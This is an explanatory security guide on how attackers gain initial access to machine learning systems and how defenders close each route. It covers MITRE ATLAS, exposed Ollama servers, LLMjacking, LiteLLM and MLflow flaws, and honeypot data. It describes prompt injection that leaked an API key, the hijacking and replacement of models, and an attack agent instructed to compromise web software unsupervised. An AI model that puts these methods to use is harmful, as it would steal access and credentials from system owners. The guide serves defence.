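# Initial access to machine learning systems: how attackers get in and how to close each way

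## The parts of a machine learning system and what counts as a way in

Initial access is the step of a cyberattack in which an outsider first gets into a system, before moving further, stealing data or doing damage. Most ways into a machine learning system, such as servers with known flaws and stolen passwords, are also ways into other networked software. Others are specific to machine learning systems, because they load model files that strangers have published and often act on text that anyone can send.

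Much of the vocabulary for these attacks comes from MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation that keeps two public catalogues of attack methods. ATT&CK covers ordinary IT, and ATLAS, which dates from 2020, covers AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS exists because ordinary security models, though still essential, miss some of the attack paths that AI introduces. To use the definitions, a defender first needs to know which parts of a system can be attacked.

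### One request through the system

A machine learning system trains a model by adjusting the model's numerical weights using example data. It also runs the trained model to answer requests, a process called inference.

Suppose a customer types a question about a late parcel into a company's help page. The application, which is the program behind the page, adds instructions for a model to the question. It usually also searches a document store, a database of manuals, policies and past cases, for relevant passages. It then sends all of this text to the model.

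Many companies use a model gateway, such as LiteLLM, which is a server that sits between applications and several model providers and holds the API keys for those providers. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the account, and the provider sees their requests as a customer's.

If the company runs its own model, the request goes instead to an inference server, software such as Ollama or vLLM that loads a trained model and answers requests to it over a network. The inference server runs on a GPU host, a machine with the graphics processors that large models need, which companies often rent from a cloud provider. On the host, the server usually runs inside a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs and keeps it apart from other programs on the machine. MITRE's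 *ATLAS* (2026) lists breaking out of a container to reach the host as an attack technique. The inference server may also have a workload identity, meaning cloud permissions that it receives automatically from the machine or container it runs in. An intruder who takes control of the server can then use those permissions to open the company's storage without a password.

A simple chatbot sends the model's answer back to the customer, which ends the request. An agent, a language model that can act through tools, may first respond with a request to look up the customer's order. The application runs that tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there, possibly calling another tool. Some tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Thousands of these servers are publicly available, and a company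 that connects one may know little about who wrote it.

### One training run through the system

Training takes in more outside material than inference does. Most commonly, a company fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on the company's own data. A scheduled job fetches an image, the stored template for a container, from a container registry and starts a container from it. The job installs software packages from a package registry such as PyPI, and each package may bring in others. It downloads the base model from a model hub such as Hugging Face. Then it reads the training data, perhaps last month's support conversations labeled by an outside contractor, and saves a new model file. The inference server loads that file and uses it to answer customers.

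Some of these downloads are programs, and others can contain them. MITRE points out that loading a model file often runs code saved inside it, even though the file looks like a table of numbers. MITRE divides the AI supply chain into six parts and grades how far attacks on each have come. Attacks through software, data, models and agent tools are graded "realized", meaning attackers have used them in real incidents. Attacks through container registries are one grade lower, at "demonstrated", and attacks through hardware are only "feasible".

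### Flaws and open doors

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, or in how it is set up, that allows a use the owner did not intend. A CVE is the public identifier that vendors, scanners and administrators all use for a known software flaw. Some of the most serious flaws allow remote code execution, which means an outsider can run code of their choice on a server. The intruder can then read whatever the server program can read, including the keys on a model gateway.

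Many ways in have no CVE. If an administrator connects an inference server to the internet without setting a password, the software is working as designed, and installing the latest version may not fix the problem. A patching report alone therefore cannot show that every way in is closed.

### How MITRE defines initial access

MITRE sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are the goals of each step, and techniques, which are the means. In ATT&CK, initial access is the tactic in which the adversary "is trying to get into your network." The foothold may last or may end when someone changes a password. In ATLAS, the goal is to gain access to the AI system, which could be a network, a mobile device or an edge device such as a sensor platform.

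A server mistakenly left without a password is also a way in under ATT&CK's wording, even if its code has no flaw. MITRE writes that the weakness in an internet-facing system "can be a software bug, a temporary glitch, or a misconfiguration."

ATLAS has seven techniques under initial access. Five of them are familiar from ordinary IT:

- exploiting a public-facing application;
- using valid accounts, which includes stolen API keys;
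- phishing;
- compromising the supply chain;
- drive-by compromise, in which the victim's browser or agent visits a harmful web page.

The other two are specific to AI. Attackers can plant text where a model will later read it, or deceive a model that controls access. In one case that MITRE records, attackers bought face photographs on an online black market, turned them into video and fed the video to a tax system's facial recognition check. The system accepted them as the people in the photographs, and they used the access to send invoices as part of a fraud.

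ATLAS does not replace ATT&CK. For example, the seven include no separate entry for ATT&CK's trusted relationship technique, in which the attacker first breaches another organisation that already has access to the victim. That organisation could be a data-labelling contractor or a company that manages GPU hosts, and a defender who worked only from ATLAS could overlook both. Both catalogues also change, so anyone who maps a system to either should record the version. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October, added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques for enterprise systems, and Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases.

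### Before entry and after it

Two tactics come before initial access in ATLAS. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information, for example by scanning a company's network for open ports or by emailing a service address to see whether an agent replies. In resource development, the attacker acquires servers, tools or accounts for later use. Neither gives the attacker a foothold, so a company that finds scans in its logs knows that someone is interested in its network but has no evidence yet of an intrusion.

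Another thirteen tactics follow initial access. MITRE defines exfiltration as trying to steal data, and impact as trying to "manipulate, interrupt, or destroy" systems and data. Copying a company's model weights is exfiltration, while mining cryptocurrency on its GPUs and degrading its model's answers are both impact. Attackers can do any of these after getting in by quite different routes, so the damage seldom reveals which route they used.

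The first reported case of LLMjacking shows that attackers can reach a model through a system unrelated to AI. LLMjacking is the use of someone else's model access or model server without permission, through a stolen key or an open endpoint. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to target ten cloud-hosted language model services. They had found the credentials on a system running a version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, with a known flaw, CVE-2021-3129. MITRE's entry on the case classifies only the Laravel exploit as initial access. The attackers then used the credentials to enter the cloud accounts, checked which models they could reach, and set up a proxy to resell access to them, which could have cost the account owners thousands of dollars a day. An investigator who examined only the model services would have found the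 charges but not the web server where the attack began.

### Using a model without breaking in

ATLAS has a separate tactic called AI Model Access, which is easy to confuse with initial access. It covers any way of reaching a model to learn about it or give it input. An attacker might query the model through its API or through a product that contains it, alter the physical scene that the model's camera records, or obtain the complete model with its weights. MITRE deliberately describes API access as "legitimate access to the inference API", since a person can open an account and send questions without breaking into anything.

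Such a person can still do harm. Researchers in one ATLAS case queried public translation services, trained a copy of the model on the translations, and used the copy to find inputs that made the real services mistranslate words or drop sentences. The case involved no initial access step, and MITRE records none. Accounts can also be misused without initial access. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and banned from using its Claude models. Anyone who had opened such an account in the ordinary way had broken Anthropic's usage policy without entering its systems, so stronger passwords and faster patching would not have prevented the misuse.

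In practice, MITRE is not always consistent about what it counts as initial access. In one exercise, a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, used a valid account on a commercial face identification service, and MITRE files the login as initial access. In another case, a security researcher was able to register an account on the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, because a server setting let anyone sign up. MITRE describes this as initial access in its text but files the step under resource development.

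A more dependable test is whether the owner meant to grant the access. Clearview AI did not mean to show its private code to strangers, so the open registration was a way in. A commercial service means to let its customers log in, so a customer's login is a way in only when someone else uses it. A stolen API key is also a way in, even though every request made with it looks normal.

A user can also start with permitted access and use it to gain access that isn't permitted. MathGPT was an application that used the language model GPT-3 to write Python code for mathematical problems, and then ran the code. The site intentionally gave model access to anyone who typed in a problem. One user suspected that the site would run whatever the model wrote, and worded requests so that the code revealed the server's API key. This was prompt injection, text from an outsider that a language model treats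 as instructions. MITRE lists prompt injection under execution, the tactic for running malicious code, but lists the infiltration of such text through a public-facing application under initial access. The distinction hardly matters for MathGPT, because both happened through the same text box. The attack worked because the site ran the model's output as code on a machine that held a secret.

### An example firm

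An invented firm that sells household appliances online shows how these parts fit together. Its support agent answers chat messages and email, looks up orders and can issue small refunds. The agent uses two commercial models, reached through a gateway, for difficult questions and an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, for routine ones. The firm runs the open-weight model on two rented GPU hosts. A document store holds manuals, return policies and resolved cases. Each month the firm fine-tunes the open-weight model on recent conversations, some of which a contractor has labelled.

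| Part | How an outsider could get in | Nearest ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| Support chat and mailbox | Sends a message that the agent treats as instructions | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| Document store | Gets similar text into a case that the firm files | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| Model gateway | Exploits a flaw in the gateway software | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
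| API keys and staff logins | Finds a key in published code, or tricks an employee | Valid Accounts; Phishing |
| Inference server | Connects to a port left open, or exploits a flaw | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| GPU hosts | Uses a stolen cloud login or an exposed management page | Valid Accounts; Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| Packages and agent tools | Publishes a tampered version that the firm installs | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
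| Model files and container images | Hides code in a file that the firm loads | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| Fine-tuning data | Writes or labels examples that the training run uses | AI Supply Chain Compromise |

These footholds differ in value to an attacker. An attacker who controls the gateway gets the keys to both commercial models. One who controls a GPU host gets the fine-tuned weights and whatever access the host's workload identity permits, which can range from very little to the whole storage account, depending on how the firm set it up. A message to the support agent may give the attacker access to the refund tool, though not control of any machine.

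The firm can patch its gateway and close its ports, but it cannot patch the package registry or the model hub, so it can only choose what to accept from them. The support mailbox is even harder to secure because its purpose is to take in text from strangers. That text can also enter the system twice, since the agent reads a message on the day it arrives and the fine-tuning run may use it as training data a month later.

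## Finding and closing inference servers open to the internet

Ollama, a popular inference server, has no login on its local API. A fresh installation is protected only because it accepts connections at 127.0.0.1, an address every computer reserves for itself, so only programs on the same machine can connect. If an administrator sets OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, the server accepts connections at every IPv4 address the machine has, and on a rented cloud host one of those is often public. According to *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, this single change is enough to put a server on the internet.

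LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* describes the typical user as a developer or researcher who follows the quick-start guide, changes the setting to reach the server from a second machine, and leaves it that way. Docker, which runs software in containers, can expose a server even if nobody changes the setting. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Ollama's own Docker example makes the port reachable from outside the host by default. Blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not help, because Docker routes the traffic around it.

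Users have asked Ollama for a built-in login since October 2023. In September 2024 the project's founder turned down working code for one and suggested using a proxy, a second server that receives each request first and can refuse it. The maintainers argue that organisations authenticate people in many different ways and that existing proxies already handle this. LeakIX calls the decision negligence and compares Ollama with the databases Redis and MongoDB, which became safer by default only after attackers had compromised thousands of installations. The comparison is inexact because both databases used to listen on all addresses by default and Ollama does not. LeakIX also asserts that nobody sets up a proxy, but a count of unprotected servers cannot establish that.

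Defaults seem to matter a great deal, though. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes a scan by the security company Intruder that covered several AI products in the same way. Open WebUI, a chat interface, requires an account unless the owner turns accounts off, and only 24 of more than 12,000 installations lacked a login. Of about 5,200 Ollama installations, 1,652 lacked one.

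### What a stranger can do with an open server

The simplest abuse, a form of LLMjacking that needs no stolen key, is to send prompts and leave the owner to pay for the electricity or the rented GPU. Ollama can also pass requests to larger models in its own cloud, so if the owner has signed the server in to an Ollama account, strangers could use up that account's allowance. Cornelißen reports that in a scan by the security company Rapid7, 79% of open servers listed at least one cloud model. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it does not know how many of the servers were signed in.

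Anyone who connects can also list the models and copy them elsewhere. For the appliance firm, that would include its fine-tuned model, which a competitor could not download from any public hub.

Outsiders can also change which models are on an open server. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, published in the newsletter insecurestack, argues that the API that lets them read from the server also lets them download models onto it, create new ones and delete existing ones, and that most coverage overlooks this. In the newsletter's test on a private server, deleting a model needed no credentials. An intruder could fill the disk with unwanted models, or create one with instructions of their own. If the new model takes the name of an old one, an application that asks for the old model by name will send its requests to the new one.

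SentinelLABS found that over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, and it rates tool-enabled endpoints without authentication as the most severe risk in its data. But the label alone doesn't show that an open server endangers connected tools, because it means only that the model can produce requests for them. The application that runs the tools may be on another machine behind a login. In that case, a stranger who talks directly to the inference server can get the model to write a tool request but can't run the tool.

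An intruder who replaces the model can gain further access, because the application may run tool calls that the intruder wrote. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) reports attempts to replace the model on decoy servers and warns that altered tool calls could compromise developers' machines.

Tools and documents are in more immediate danger when the application itself is open. Marr found 92 installations of Flowise, a program for building agents, that showed their workflows to anyone. One listed many saved credentials. Flowise hid their values, but a visitor might still have been able to use the tools that relied on the credentials. An open server also lets strangers try to exploit any flaw in its software without logging in.

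### Why the scans disagree

Published counts of open Ollama servers range from about a thousand to 175,000, mostly because the teams counted different things over different lengths of time. In the earliest study covered here, Cisco researchers found servers using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, then sent each one a simple arithmetic problem.

| Scan | Period | Method | What it counted | Result |
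|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan, filtered by default port and product name | Servers found, then those that answered the sum | 1,139 found, 214 answered |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | Repeated scans | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | 2026 | Its own continuous scan | Servers with no login | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan, filtered by product label | Servers in the index | Over 25,000 |
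| Marr | Published by May 2026 | Host names suggesting AI, taken mainly from public certificate logs | Servers that listed a model and answered "Hello" | 1,652 of about 5,200 |
| Rapid7, via Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | One scan | Open servers, then those with traces of strangers | 7,675 open, 4,209 with traces |

The 175,108 is a total over nearly ten months, so fewer servers were open at any one time. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the hosts only once. Another 13%, about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of the observations. All 7.23 million observations average about 24,700 a day, so if the scans recorded each open host roughly once a day, the number open on a typical day was close to insecurestack's figure. Home internet connections also change address, so one machine may have been counted as several hosts.

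insecurestack presents its April search as a repeat of Cisco's and reads the result as a 22-fold increase, while allowing that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama. The two searches were not the same. Cisco's filter required Ollama's default port, and insecurestack's relied on Shodan's own product label, which can also match servers on other ports. In an excerpt from its own scans, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, most Ollama hosts on two Amazon networks were on non-default ports, so the choice of filter could matter a lot. An index like Shodan's may also keep servers that have closed since its last visit. A better sign of growth comes from Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, who reports Censys's finding that exposed AI tools increased by that much in nine months. This covers more products than Ollama.

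Marr also concludes that the problem is getting worse because 31% of servers answered Intruder and only 18% answered Cisco, but the two percentages have different denominators. Cisco counted all the servers it found, most of which had no model loaded, while Intruder counted only servers that had already listed a model. That difference could account for the entire rise. Servers that didn't reply might have been slow or overloaded rather than protected by a login. Intruder's sample also leaves out servers without a name that hinted at their purpose.

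*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports an even broader count by Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026. Only 2% of them required HTTP authentication. The other 98% were not necessarily all usable by strangers, because an application can ask for a login on its own page instead.

The teams also disagree about who owns the open servers. LeakIX says they are cloud deployments, not hobbyists' machines at home. But its four largest host networks account for only about a third of its total, so many of the rest could be on home connections. SentinelLABS placed 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, though under a different grouping large cloud providers and home or telecom networks each had 32%. A company should therefore check both its cloud deployments and home networks, including the home machines of employees who experiment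 with models.

### Signs that strangers have already been in

Rapid7's scan is unusual because it looked for earlier visitors. When an outsider downloads or creates a model, the model's name stays in the server's list until someone deletes it. Rapid7 found names it attributed to outsiders on 4,209 of the 7,675 open servers, or 54.8%. Cornelißen gives the breakdown, in which one server can appear more than once:

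- 3,091 had marker names, some containing the server's own address;
- 1,817 had models fetched from a bare numerical address;
- 1,721 had models from free tunnels or throwaway registries;
- 1,190 had names of well-known commercial models, probably attached to small ones;
- 55 had names that encoded file paths, including paths to password files and cloud settings.

Most of the markers look like tests. When a server fetches a model from a stranger's address, the stranger learns that the server accepts commands and can make outbound connections. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the servers' owners had apparently not noticed them for months.

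The 54.8% measures how often outsiders changed a server, not how often they used its model. Someone who only sends prompts leaves no name in the list, and an intruder can delete a name afterwards, so the share of servers with visitors may be higher. The share that suffered real harm may be much lower, because the scan only read the lists and did not establish that anyone obtained a file or used an owner's cloud account. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* also reports Rapid7's warning that exposure counts should leave out probable decoys, which imitate open servers and collect traces of attack.

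### What honeypots record

Those decoys, or honeypots, show what visitors try to do. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, put 14 of them online in late October 2026, made to look like badly configured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. The first malicious request came within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

Few of these visitors did more than gather information about the server. Requests for model lists, versions and server health came from 9,853 addresses, while 630 used a model without permission and 342 tampered with model or administration functions. Only 32 tried to remove a model's safety limits or extract its instructions. Many of those who used a model were testing it. One test was a riddle about sheep, with numbers that changed each time so that a prepared answer would fail. Someone planning to resell access or run attacks on the model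 would have reason to test it this way.

Some visitors also looked for MCP servers, though that doesn't show they attacked through one. Lenhard gives 2,161 as the number of requests in the text but as the number of addresses in a table. The number of addresses is more likely, because the table also lists these probes as 1.4% of all requests, or about 6,000.

Earlier honeypots also drew heavy traffic. The blog HackingPassion reports that the security company Pillar Security tracked 35,000 attack sessions in December and January, about 972 a day, and that attackers resell the access they gain. It also reports 91,000 sessions on GreyNoise's honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. One campaign sent 80,000 inventory requests in 11 days. These totals measure the volume of scanning, and a handful of operators could account for most of it.

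Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the operators of an attack agent mistook a Symantec honeypot for an open model and sent it their entire working prompt. They instructed the model to scan for new targets, break into common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, and they allowed it up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request included about 74 tool definitions, which describe the tools a model can ask for. Under the usual arrangement, the hijacked model would choose each step and the operators' own program would carry it out.

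The owner of such a server would pay for the computing used to plan attacks on other people, while the agent's operators stayed anonymous and avoided bans by a commercial provider. A day later, a request from another address asked the decoy to decode a string that contained a script for installing mining software. The decoy ran neither the agent's instructions nor the script. Symantec therefore has good evidence of what the operators wanted, but the decoy provided no evidence that the agent can complete an attack with the kind of small model found on most open servers.

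Other companies have seen similar use. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who, between March and May 2026, used decoy servers as the model behind offensive tools. Sysdig, which coined the term LLMjacking, now also tracks the use of LLMjacking to power autonomous attack tools.

### Taking inventory and scanning from outside

The first step is to list every machine in the company that runs a model. Checking cloud accounts, container hosts and spending on GPU rental will find most official deployments. Finding unofficial ones, such as the rented servers Cornelißen mentions that someone set up "just for testing", takes more asking around. The company can also search public certificate logs for names under its own domains, as Intruder did for other people's. None of this will find an unnamed server that an employee pays for personally. Staff are more likely to admit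 to one if the company offers a safe replacement instead of a reprimand.

The list should cover more than Ollama, since vLLM, llama.cpp and LM Studio also serve models over a network. Cisco notes that such programs often share default ports with unrelated software. A port number alone is therefore not enough to identify a model server.

The next step is to scan the company's own addresses from outside. The tester should use a different network, such as a phone connection with the company VPN switched off, because a server may be reachable from the office but not from the internet, or the reverse. Requesting the list of models is enough to test a server and changes nothing on it. If the server returns a list, even an empty one, the API is open. About four in five of the servers Cisco found had no model ready to answer, but a stranger could still load one.

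A timeout is much weaker evidence, because the same server may still respond on another port, over IPv6, through a domain name, or through a tunnel (a service that gives a machine behind a firewall a public address). The scan needs to try each of these, and to run more than once. SentinelLABS saw over a third of hosts only once in 293 days, and a laptop switched off during the scan will look closed. A Shodan alert is easy to add, but it covers only servers Shodan has already found and identified.

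Cisco suggests changing default ports and removing product names from server responses to make scanning harder. These changes may deter the least persistent attackers, but they also make the server harder for its owner's security staff to find, and they do not stop anyone who finds it from using it.

### Closing the server

If only programs on the same machine need the model, the server should go back to listening on 127.0.0.1. With Docker, the administrator also has to restrict the published port to that address, including in any saved configuration files. Docker versions before 28.0.0 can still let other machines on the same local network segment reach the port, so the administrator should update them.

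Programs on the same machine, including the user's browser, can still reach a server that listens only locally. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a web page changes where its own name points, so that the browser treats a local server as part of the page's site. Ollama versions before 0.1.29 allowed this, according to Tenable's *Ollama &lt; 0.1.29 DNS Rebinding* (2024). Later versions check which site a request comes from, but the check can fail when the server listens on any address other than the local one. Cross (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack*, describes a Windows set-up of NVIDIA's agent software that created this situation. An internet scan might well have reported the machine as closed, but a malicious page could have written hidden instructions into a model, where they would have stayed for every later conversation.

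Many servers cannot listen only locally because other machines have to connect to them. For example, the appliance firm's gateway, and nothing else, has to reach two GPU hosts. The firm can put all three machines on a private network, have the inference servers listen only on their private addresses, and set the firewall to accept connections only from the gateway. Staff who need access from elsewhere can use a VPN. Because Docker bypasses ufw, the firm should test the firewall from a second machine.

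A server on a private network still needs a login, because an intruder may already be on the network, perhaps through an infected laptop. Ollama has no login of its own, so an authenticating proxy has to supply one. Ollama's documentation can mislead on this point. Cornelißen points out that the proxy example in its FAQ only forwards requests, and the administrator must add the login. The FAQ's examples with two tunnel services also lack a login, and following them as written would give the server a public address that strangers could use without logging in.

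A proxy also fails if the original port stays open, because visitors can bypass the proxy. A plain login gives every user the whole API, including the functions that delete and replace models. It is safer to let applications only send prompts and to reserve model management for administrators. The proxy can limit how many requests each user sends, and it should keep a log because Ollama does not log requests by default, according to LeakIX. The proxy will accept a stolen login, but the limit reduces the damage and the log leaves a record.

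The firewall can also allow outgoing connections only to the model registries the company uses, which would have blocked many of the downloads that Rapid7 found. This would not have stopped an agent like the one Symantec described from using the model, because the model's answers return over the connection the attacker opened. A company that runs only local models can also turn off Ollama's cloud functions, so that an intruder can't use its paid account.

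### Checking again

After each change, someone should repeat the outside scan and also test from inside the network and through the proxy without credentials. These checks should also run on a schedule and after every new deployment, because a copied configuration file or a quick experiment can expose a server again. Continuous monitoring shortens the gap between checks but misses anything the scan itself misses.

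After closing the port, the company should check for signs of intrusion during the weeks it was open. It should compare the server's models with those its staff installed, and look for names that contain numerical addresses, tunnel domains or words such as "beacon" and "probe". Nobody should run an unfamiliar model to see what it does. A list with no suspicious models is only partly reassuring, because visitors who only sent prompts would leave no trace in it.

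If nobody can explain an entry, Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised, so deleting the model is not enough. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting the server and saving the model list, the logs and if possible the disk before removing anything, then replacing every credential the server could read and rebuilding it from scratch. The old configuration needs a review before reuse because it may contain the setting that exposed the server to the internet.

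## Patching and isolating gateways, serving engines and workflow tools

A login keeps strangers out only if the software checks every request correctly. In 2026, researchers and attackers found serious flaws in gateways such as LiteLLM, in inference servers such as LMDeploy, and in workflow tools such as Langflow and MLflow, which teams use to build agents and keep track of models. The same few mistakes recur across these products, so a firm that knows them can switch off or isolate the riskiest features before anyone publishes the next flaw.

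### Logins that fail open

LiteLLM can connect agents to MCP servers as well as to models, and it normally accepts only requests that carry a valid LiteLLM key. Some MCP servers use OAuth, a login system in which the caller brings a token from another service, so LiteLLM also had a fallback that passed such tokens along. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026), an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, a made-up token could trigger the fallback. LiteLLM then replaced the failed key check with an empty user record and let the request through to the MCP tools. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the flaw, explains in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that the empty record carried no restrictions. If the appliance firm had connected its refund tool through the gateway, a stranger could have called the tool.

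Engineers call this failing open, because an error in the check grants access instead of refusing it. A firm testing its gateway should send one request with no key and another with an invalid key, since the code may handle the two differently.

Attackers don't need to bypass a login on some gateways. Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the internet and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no key, according to Corgea, a company that sells code-scanning tools.

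### A test feature that starts any program

Many MCP servers run on the same machine as the software that uses them. The gateway starts such a server itself, so the server's configuration has to include the command that starts it. LiteLLM let users test a configuration before saving it, and the test ran whatever command the configuration contained. Any valid key was enough to run the test, including the low-privilege keys that a company gives to ordinary users, according to MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-42271. A contractor with a key for sending prompts could have taken over the machine that held every provider's key.

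*Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), by LiteLLM's founders, describes the fix. The test functions now require an administrator's role, and the gateway starts only programs on a short list. That list includes Python, Node and Docker, which can run almost any code, so the role check gives most of the protection. The notice uses a different identifier for the problem, CVE-2026-30623, so a firm that searches its records for only one of the two numbers may miss the fix.

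Dholakia and Jaffer also wrote in April that nobody could exploit the flaw without a valid key. A second flaw, in a library that LiteLLM uses, removed that protection. The library, Starlette, handles web requests for FastAPI, a framework that much of the Python software for AI runs on. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) explains that Starlette rebuilt the address of each request by joining the Host header, which names the site the caller wants, to the path of the page. Starlette did not check that the header was well formed, so a malformed one could make the rebuilt path differ from the real one. Starlette used the real path to choose the page, but many applications used the rebuilt path to decide whether to require a login. They could therefore allow a request for a protected page without a login because the rebuilt path matched a public page.

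On 1 June, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai combined the two flaws to run commands on LiteLLM servers without a key, as they report in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026). The severity score rose from 8.7 to the maximum of 10. A company that had postponed the LiteLLM update because the attack needed a key no longer had that reason to wait.

Starlette's advisory scored the Starlette flaw 6.5, or moderate, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48710* gives the same rating. The researchers who discovered it call it critical, and SecWest's *BadHost* argues that the official score badly understates the effect on AI software. The ratings differ because the official score covers the library alone, where the flaw only produces a wrong path, while the higher rating counts the harm in applications that use the path to decide who gets access. The official score therefore can't tell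 a firm how its own gateway uses the path, and a rule that reserves urgent updates for "critical" flaws would not have covered this one.

Updating LiteLLM did not necessarily update Starlette. Horizon3.ai says LiteLLM 1.83.7, which it dates to 8 May, has newer Starlette dependencies, but SecWest dates the Starlette fix to 21 May, so that LiteLLM release cannot have required the fixed version. OSTIF warns that AI tools often include their own copy of Starlette inside a container, where a check of the host's installed packages will not find it. Administrators therefore have to inspect and rebuild the container images as well.

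### Servers that fetch addresses for strangers

In server-side request forgery, an outsider gives a server an address and the server fetches it. Because the request comes from inside the company's network, it can reach machines that the outsider cannot. On a rented host, the most valuable target is often the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where programs get temporary credentials for their workload identity.

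LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, answers questions about images. A request can contain an image's web address, and older versions fetched any address without checking whether it was internal. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attacker using this flaw on a decoy in April 2026. In ten requests over eight minutes, the attacker asked for the machine's Amazon cloud credentials, looked for databases and a management page on the same host, and tested whether the server could contact an outside address. The attacker also tried a function that can disconnect parts of a cluster and that required no login by default.

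No working exploit for the flaw was public at the time. Sysdig thinks the advisory was enough to write one, because it identified the file, the parameter and the missing check. Sysdig also argues that language models help attackers turn such advisories into exploits faster. That is plausible, but nothing in the session shows that this attacker used a language model.

MLflow checked for internal addresses, but attackers found a way around the check. An MLflow server can notify another address when a model changes, and users can try this with a test function. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the record of CVE-2026-64849, explains that the function checked only the first address, then followed redirects and looked up the host name a second time. An address that passed the check could therefore still lead to an internal one. The function also returned the response to the caller, who could read any credentials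 in it. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* adds that the server required no login for this function by default.

An attacker can also use the same kind of flaw to send a gateway's requests to an outside server. LiteLLM has a function that tests the connection to a model provider, and the gateway includes its key in the call. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attackers who tried to redirect this call to their own servers, which would have received the key. LiteLLM had already fixed an earlier version of the problem, CVE-2024-6587, but the attackers' method bypassed the fix in several later releases. The protection in the MLflow case also proved incomplete, so a changelog note that a product now blocks internal addresses is a weak reason to give that product unrestricted network access.

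### Unsafe messages and malformed files

Large models often run as several processes, sometimes on several machines, that exchange messages. Many inference servers use the ZeroMQ library for this. Its Python version includes a function that decodes messages with pickle, a Python format that can run code as a program reads it. If an outsider can reach a port where a process decodes messages this way, a single message can give them remote code execution.

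The security company Oligo reported in 2025 that developers had copied this mistake from one project to another, and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Oligo had first found it in Meta's Llama Stack. Meta fixed that flaw, CVE-2024-50050, by switching to JSON, a format that carries only data. Oligo then found similar code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, among others. One SGLang file had a note that its author had adapted it from vLLM. A CVE usually covers one product, and updating the original does not fix the copies. Whichever inference server a company uses, the ports for these messages should accept connections only from other machines in the cluster.

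CVE-2026-7482 lets an attacker leak memory from an Ollama server using a malformed model file. A model file lists the size of each block of weights before the data. If the loader accepts a listed size larger than the real one, it reads past the end of the data into whatever the server holds next in memory, which may include keys or parts of other users' conversations. The leaked memory can end up in a new model that the attacker then copies elsewhere. Blocking public access to the server removes the easiest way to exploit the flaw, but updating Ollama is what stops people who already have permission to add models from exploiting it.

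### How soon attackers try a new flaw

Most of the published times from disclosure to first attack come from Sysdig's decoys. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, reports that someone tried to exploit a login bypass in PraisonAI, a framework for running teams of agents, less than four hours after its disclosure. For LMDeploy, Sysdig measured 12 hours and 31 minutes. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) puts the first attempt on Langflow within 20 hours and the first theft of data from a decoy at just under 25 hours. Attacks on CVE-2026-40217, another LiteLLM flaw, began later, and Zenity's decoys recorded the first ones within five days.

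Suppose a firm installs updates once a week at a fixed hour, every fix is ready when the flaw becomes public, and disclosure is equally likely at any hour. The firm will wait an average of three and a half days after disclosure to install a fix. Its chance of updating before the first attack is the number of hours from disclosure to that attack divided by 168, the number of hours in a week. If the firm updates daily, the divisor is 24.

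| Flaw | Time to first attack | Source | Weekly update comes first | Daily update comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-44338 | Under 4 hours | Clark | At most 2% | At most 17% |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | 12.5 hours | Sysdig | 7% | 52% |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Within 20 hours | SC Media, from Sysdig | At most 12% | At most 83% |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-40217 | Within 5 days | Zenity | At most 71% | 100% |

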